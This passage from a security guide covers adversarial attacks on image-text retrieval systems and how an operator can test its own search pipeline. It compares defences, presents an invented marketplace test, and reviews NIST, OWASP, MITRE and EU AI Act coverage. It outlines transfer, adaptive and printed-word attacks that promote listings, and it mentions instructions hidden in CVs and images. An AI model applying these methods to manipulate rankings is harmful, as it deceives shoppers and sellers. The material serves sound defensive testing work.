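Rejecting every upload from an unknown source is rarely practical. Pathak and Sharma point out that to wrongly reject at most 1% of honest uploads, the operator would already have to trust the sources of at least 99% of them. They suggest using records to decide which natural hubs to admit, but they haven't tested the combination, and their comparison covers only text.

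### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Stops | Misses | Cost | Measured on image-text systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression or blur | Many perturbations made without it in mind | Adaptive perturbations, printed words, visible edits | Little computing, some accuracy | Yes |
| Purifying embeddings | Many small perturbations | Printed words, visible edits | Several encoder passes per picture | Only for classification |
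| Gate before the index | General hubs | Groups of quiet uploads | 3.1% more time per item, and review of most natural hubs | No, text only |
| Watching which queries find new uploads | Groups of quiet uploads | Slow uploads, fake searches, popular queries | Search logs and regular analysis | No, text only |
| HubScan | General hubs, and topic hubs if it scans each topic | Hubs added since the last scan, many topic hubs in a global scan | 2,000 reviews per million items at a 0.2% budget | Partly, with hubs planted as embeddings |
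| Encoding stored items again | Embeddings written straight into the database | Altered pictures | One encoder pass per picture | No, text only |
| Querybank normalisation | General hubs | Topic and word hubs | A comparison with the whole bank for every new picture | Yes |
| Cheaper normalisation | General hubs in first place | General hubs in the top ten for 45.2% of searches | Over 100 times faster than the full version | Yes |
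| Second, unrelated model | Probably hubs made for other models | Attacks on both models, printed words | A second encoder pass and index | Only indirectly |
| Query limits | Slow query attacks | Transfer and white-box attacks | Inconvenience for heavy users | No |
| Upload records | Further uploads from a known attacker | New accounts | Storage and staff time | No |

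## Testing a deployed system and finding the gaps

An operator can't determine from published results whether its own defences work, because those results come from tests with other encoders, smaller galleries and attackers with different goals. It has to attack a copy of its own system and count the failures.

### Write down the harm

The team should start by describing, in one sentence, what must not happen. That sentence determines what to count.

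| Product | Harm to prevent | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace search | A listing appears in searches that have nothing to do with it | Searches with an unwanted listing in the first ten results |
| Document assistant | A user gets a false answer that an outsider planted | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
| Image filter | A banned picture goes online | Banned pictures published, at the current rate of false alarms |
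| Agent that operates a screen | The agent pays or deletes something the user didn't want | Wrong actions completed, after any request for approval |

A paper's attack success rate may not measure this harm. An attack that raises a picture's similarity to a query from 0.10 to 0.25 may meet its designer's goal and still leave the picture in 4,000th place. Average search quality can understate the harm, since R@10 barely fell when Zhang and colleagues planted a hub that reached the top ten in nearly every search.

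The team should still record the success rate at each stage, because it shows where an attack fails. If most altered pictures reach the shortlist and then drop out, the product depends on its reranker to block the attack, so replacing the reranker would require a new test.

### Copy the whole pipeline

The copy should include everything between the upload and the result: recompression, resizing, the encoder, any shortening of the embeddings, the index, the business rules and the reranker. The team should submit altered pictures as saved files, just as a seller would. To check the copy, the team can run a few hundred ordinary searches on both systems and compare the results.

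Small differences between the tested system and the deployed one can change the results. Many companies run a quantized encoder, which stores its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy, that quantized models inherit the original's weaknesses and add new ones. The team should therefore attack the quantized version if that is what customers use. The test should also match the product's image resolution. Clipstral processes pictures at their original size, so a test that first shrinks them to 224 by 224 pixels, as older CLIP models require, would give the wrong answer for a product that doesn't shrink them.

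The test copy should include the complete gallery if possible. If it holds a random 20,000 of a shop's two million listings, a picture ranked tenth in the copy would rank around 1,000th in the real shop. The test would therefore greatly exaggerate how easily an attacker can promote a picture, and understate how easily they can hide one.

### Choose the attacks

If the encoder came from a public model, the team should use that model as a surrogate to simulate an attacker who has guessed or read which model the company uses. The team should also use several surrogates whose design and training history differ from the encoder's, to simulate an attacker who doesn't know which model it is. Finally, the team should attack with the encoder's own weights to learn what would happen if they leaked.

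Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, show how much the choice of attack affects a test's results. They computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, with a budget of 16/255. A basic attack made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.6% of the pictures. The success rate fell to 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on a vision transformer. GRA, a stronger attack, raised those two rates to 84.6% and 46.3%. A team that tested the transformer with only the basic attack would have underestimated the risk.

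Some attacks need no surrogate model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. The detector had sent 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts, and the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A test of an image search product should therefore include printed words and simple edits as well as optimised perturbations.

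The team should run every attack three times: without defences, with defences, and with defences after adapting the attack to beat them. Without the first run, the team can't tell whether a defence stopped the attack or the attack would have failed anyway.

### An invented marketplace

Suppose a marketplace has two million listings and searches them with a public SigLIP model fine-tuned on its own products. To defend the search, it recompresses every upload and uses a second encoder to reorder the first 100 results. It wants to keep unrelated listings out of the first ten results of popular searches.

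The team takes 300 product photographs from different sellers and pairs each with a different popular search unrelated to it. The team alters each photograph to match its paired search, uploads the photographs one at a time so that they don't compete with each other, and runs each search with wording it didn't use to compute the attack. The table shows how many of the 300 reach the top ten. All the figures are invented.

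| Pictures | No defences | With defences | Adapted to the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 1 | – |
| Altered with the marketplace's own encoder | 285 | 120 | 246 |
| Altered with the public SigLIP model | 78 | 0 | 33 |
| Altered with unrelated models | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Printed with a word from the search | 60 | 57 | – |

The unaltered pictures are the control. Encoders make mistakes without any attack, and a test without a control may count those mistakes as successful attacks. This seems to have happened in Wang, Ge and colleagues' results, because their formula counts every wrong answer. The basic attack scored 39.7% on a classifier trained to resist attacks and 7.5% on the undefended transformer, most likely because the resistant classifier gets many unaltered pictures wrong.

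The adapted attack, which allows for recompression and also optimises against a public model similar to the second encoder, gets 33 of 300 pictures through, or 11%. With only 300 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 15%. If the team had stopped after the second column, it would have reported that the defences block every attack from outside except printed words.

To estimate the harm, the team multiplies this rate by the number of listings an attacker can upload and the number of people who would see them. If he uploads 1,000 listings and customers type each search 200 times a day, the result is

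1,000 × 0.11 × 200 = 22,000 unwanted appearances a day

Printed words would do more harm, with 38,000 appearances a day at 19%, and anyone can add a word to a photograph. This marketplace should deal with them before paying for a more robust encoder.

Defences can make search worse, so the team should use the same test to measure how often ordinary searches still find the right product and how many honest listings the defences push down. Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating robustness and accuracy together for this reason. Agreeing on acceptable rates before seeing the results also helps.

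### What no successes in 300 attempts means

The public SigLIP model got no pictures past the unadapted defences, but that doesn't make the success rate zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that all 300 attempts fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. At a rate of 0.5%, the test would still produce no successes 22% of the time.

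The bound applies only to the attack the team tried, against that version of the system, with pictures and searches like those in the sample. In the example, the bound for the original attack is 1%, while the adapted attack succeeds 11% of the time. A new encoder or reranker also invalidates the old result.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the team had instead used 30 searches with ten pictures each, and that success depended almost entirely on the search. It would then have had only about 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be 9.5%.

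Even a true attack success rate of 1% is high for a marketplace. An attacker who uploads 1,000 listings can expect ten successes, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. With 20 listings, that chance is 18%, so limiting the number of listings per new account can reduce the risk considerably if attackers can't easily open more.

The team would need about 58,000 attempts with no success to show with 95% confidence that 1,000 uploads have at most a 5% chance of producing even one success. If each altered picture took ten seconds to compute, this would take one graphics card about a week. A marketplace could run this test for its most important searches, but the result would cover only the attacks the team tried.

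### Mistakes that make a test misleading

Testing only white-box attacks can miss weaknesses that a weaker attacker could exploit. Some teams test this way because they assume that a system that resists the strongest attacker will resist weaker ones. But a defence such as the rounding in JPEG compression can hide the gradient without removing the weakness, so a perturbation computed on another model may still work. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers broke several such defences by substituting an approximate gradient. If a transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack on the same system, the white-box attack is probably faulty.

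Testing only with attacks built on old CLIP models is also risky. An attack built on a 2021 model may fail on a 2026 encoder merely because the two differ, but an attacker can download the newer model, or a closely related one, and build the attack on that. Even familiar models may have changed, and Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that a widely used software library now supplies more robust weights for its ResNet models. They recommend testing with those weights.

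A perturbation can disappear when the team saves the picture. Attack programs calculate with decimals, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 120 that is raised by 0.4 is saved as 120, and one that is raised by 1.6 is saved as 122. This rounding matters most when the attack is limited to small changes, such as 2/255. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several studies had tested unsaved pictures, so their success rates may not apply to uploaded files. They recommend saving every picture as a PNG or JPEG before the test.

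Many published attacks also rewrite the user's query, which a seller can't do. A team that adapts the code for one of these attacks should turn off the query rewriting before it records any results.

The most serious mistake is never testing a defence adaptively. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it themselves, but acknowledge that this takes time, so many evaluations are less rigorous. A company can give the job to an engineer who didn't build the defence but can read its code.

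An adaptive attack may fail because it contains a bug. The team can check for this by raising the perturbation budget step by step. At 255/255, the attacker could replace a photo of a scooter with one of a bicycle, which should rank well for "bicycle". If the attack still fails at that budget, the team should fix it before trusting the result at 8/255.

Unequal computing time can also distort comparisons. Many recent attacks improve transfer by calculating gradients on multiple copies of each picture. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that some newer methods did no better than established ones under equal conditions, and they ask researchers to report how much computing each attack uses. An operator comparing defences should allow the same computing time for the attack on each one. Otherwise, a defence may look better only because the attack on it stopped earlier.

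### What security standards cover

None of the main standards sets a pass mark for such a test. NIST's current taxonomy, the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, covers transfer attacks and recommends adaptive testing, but it is voluntary and doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. It also notes that results from different papers often can't be compared because reliable benchmarks are lacking.

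According to the taxonomy, defences built for changes to one kind of input are unlikely to withstand attacks on several at once. A shop that indexes both photographs and descriptions therefore needs to test them together, because the same seller supplies both.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers search indexes more directly. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes leaks between customers who share an index, the recovery of source material from embeddings, and poisoned data. It recommends access controls, checks on data sources and permanent logs of what the system retrieves. Those measures help protect a document index from theft, and the logs would help trace an altered picture. But the entry doesn't mention perturbed images or transfer attacks. Its example of poisoned data is a CV with instructions in white text on a white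 background. The entry also advises accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, which a public marketplace can't do.

OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications in September. Vector and embedding weaknesses are now ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the security company Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that their scope hasn't changed. The entry on prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images. That helps with images that contain instructions for a language model, but it doesn't cover an altered image of a scooter that ranks first for "bicycle", because that image contains no instructions.

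According to Invicti, the ranking is based three quarters on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Such databases mostly record software flaws. A shop that finds a seller's altered photograph would probably delete it without reporting it, so a low ranking is weak evidence that these attacks are rare.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, has the most precise description of transfer attacks. The *Black-Box Transfer* entry in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, gives the definition and the code AML.T0043.002, which an operator can use to label test results. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through the files and other digital objects that both involve. It lists no such objects for this attack yet, so an operator won't find a recommended defence there.

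MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) also describes how attackers prepare by reading a company's papers and technical blogs to learn which models it uses, then downloading similar ones. Much of this happens on the attacker's own computer, where the company can't see it. Wayfair's and Mercari's publications about their encoders would help an attacker do this, though they also help customers and researchers judge the products. According to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), ATLAS now has monthly updates and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, so an operator should note which version it used.

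### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate.

The EU has postponed this duty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes recruitment, so it would probably cover an assistant that ranks job applicants from images of their CVs. Annex I includes machinery, so it may cover some robots. Neither annex normally covers ordinary product search or private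 photo libraries.

Buyers should check what "robustness" means in a supplier's compliance documents, because a robustness report may cover dark or blurred photographs but no attacks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals with errors and faults under robustness, but with adversarial examples under cybersecurity. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also lists robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions" separately from cybersecurity tests.

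Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and Article 13 adds the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which they have tested it. Without a common method, two suppliers could report figures that a buyer can't compare. Article 15 therefore asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant measures. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in these provisions, as well as differences between their legal terms and those of machine learning research that such benchmarks would have to resolve.

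### What suppliers disclose

Mistral's announcement of Clipstral compares it with 14 other open-weight encoders on 37 sets of retrieval and classification tests and gives no results under attack. A buyer can learn how well the encoder finds unaltered pictures, but not how far a perturbation of 8/255 would move a picture up the ranking. This announcement doesn't show what other suppliers publish, so buyers need to ask each one.

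A useful answer would give the attack, the surrogate models, the perturbation budget and the gallery size. It would also state whether the testers saved the pictures as ordinary files, changed only the pictures, and adapted the attack to any defence. Without these details, a buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim of "95% robust", because the figure might refer to random noise or to an attack on a model unlike the supplier's.

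A buyer using open weights can run the white-box test without the supplier's help. If the encoder is rented, the buyer has to rely on query and transfer attacks and should first get the provider's permission. The contract should also require the provider to give notice before changing the encoder, since a change would invalidate earlier test results.

### What is missing

Several tests would answer questions that operators face now:

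- **Current encoders.** Researchers should repeat the picture-only transfer attacks on SigLIP 2, Clipstral and Alibaba's embedding models, with each one as surrogate and as target.
- **Large galleries.** A test with millions of products would show whether a transferred hub can still reach the top ten.
- **Printed words in search.** A test on a real catalogue would show how far a printed word moves a listing up the results.
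- **Promotion against robust encoders.** Encoders trained with methods such as TRAG need tests with attacks that promote a picture.
- **Adaptive attacks on screening.** HubScan and querybank normalisation both need tests on image search with attacks designed to beat them.
- **Partial control of a screen.** Researchers should test MissClick with an attacker who controls only one advertisement.

Tests of large galleries and printed words deserve priority because they cover attackers who are present in every open marketplace and need no access to the model. A shop could run both tests on its own catalogue and publish the rates without revealing its encoder.

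Suppliers could add a short table of attack results to each model's documentation, with the conditions listed above. Publishing the results of a standard attack would give attackers little help when the weights are already public. For a private encoder, the supplier could share the details only with customers.

The hardest gap to fill is the lack of reports of real attacks. The prominent real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involve face recognition, fraudulent web pages and malware, so they don't show how often people manipulate image search. A shop that finds an altered listing should record the encoder version and how staff noticed the alteration, along with its upload and search records. Shops could share these details and the original files through an industry group without naming the seller. The files would show whether sellers compute perturbations or, like the people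 behind the fraudulent web pages, rely on simple edits.
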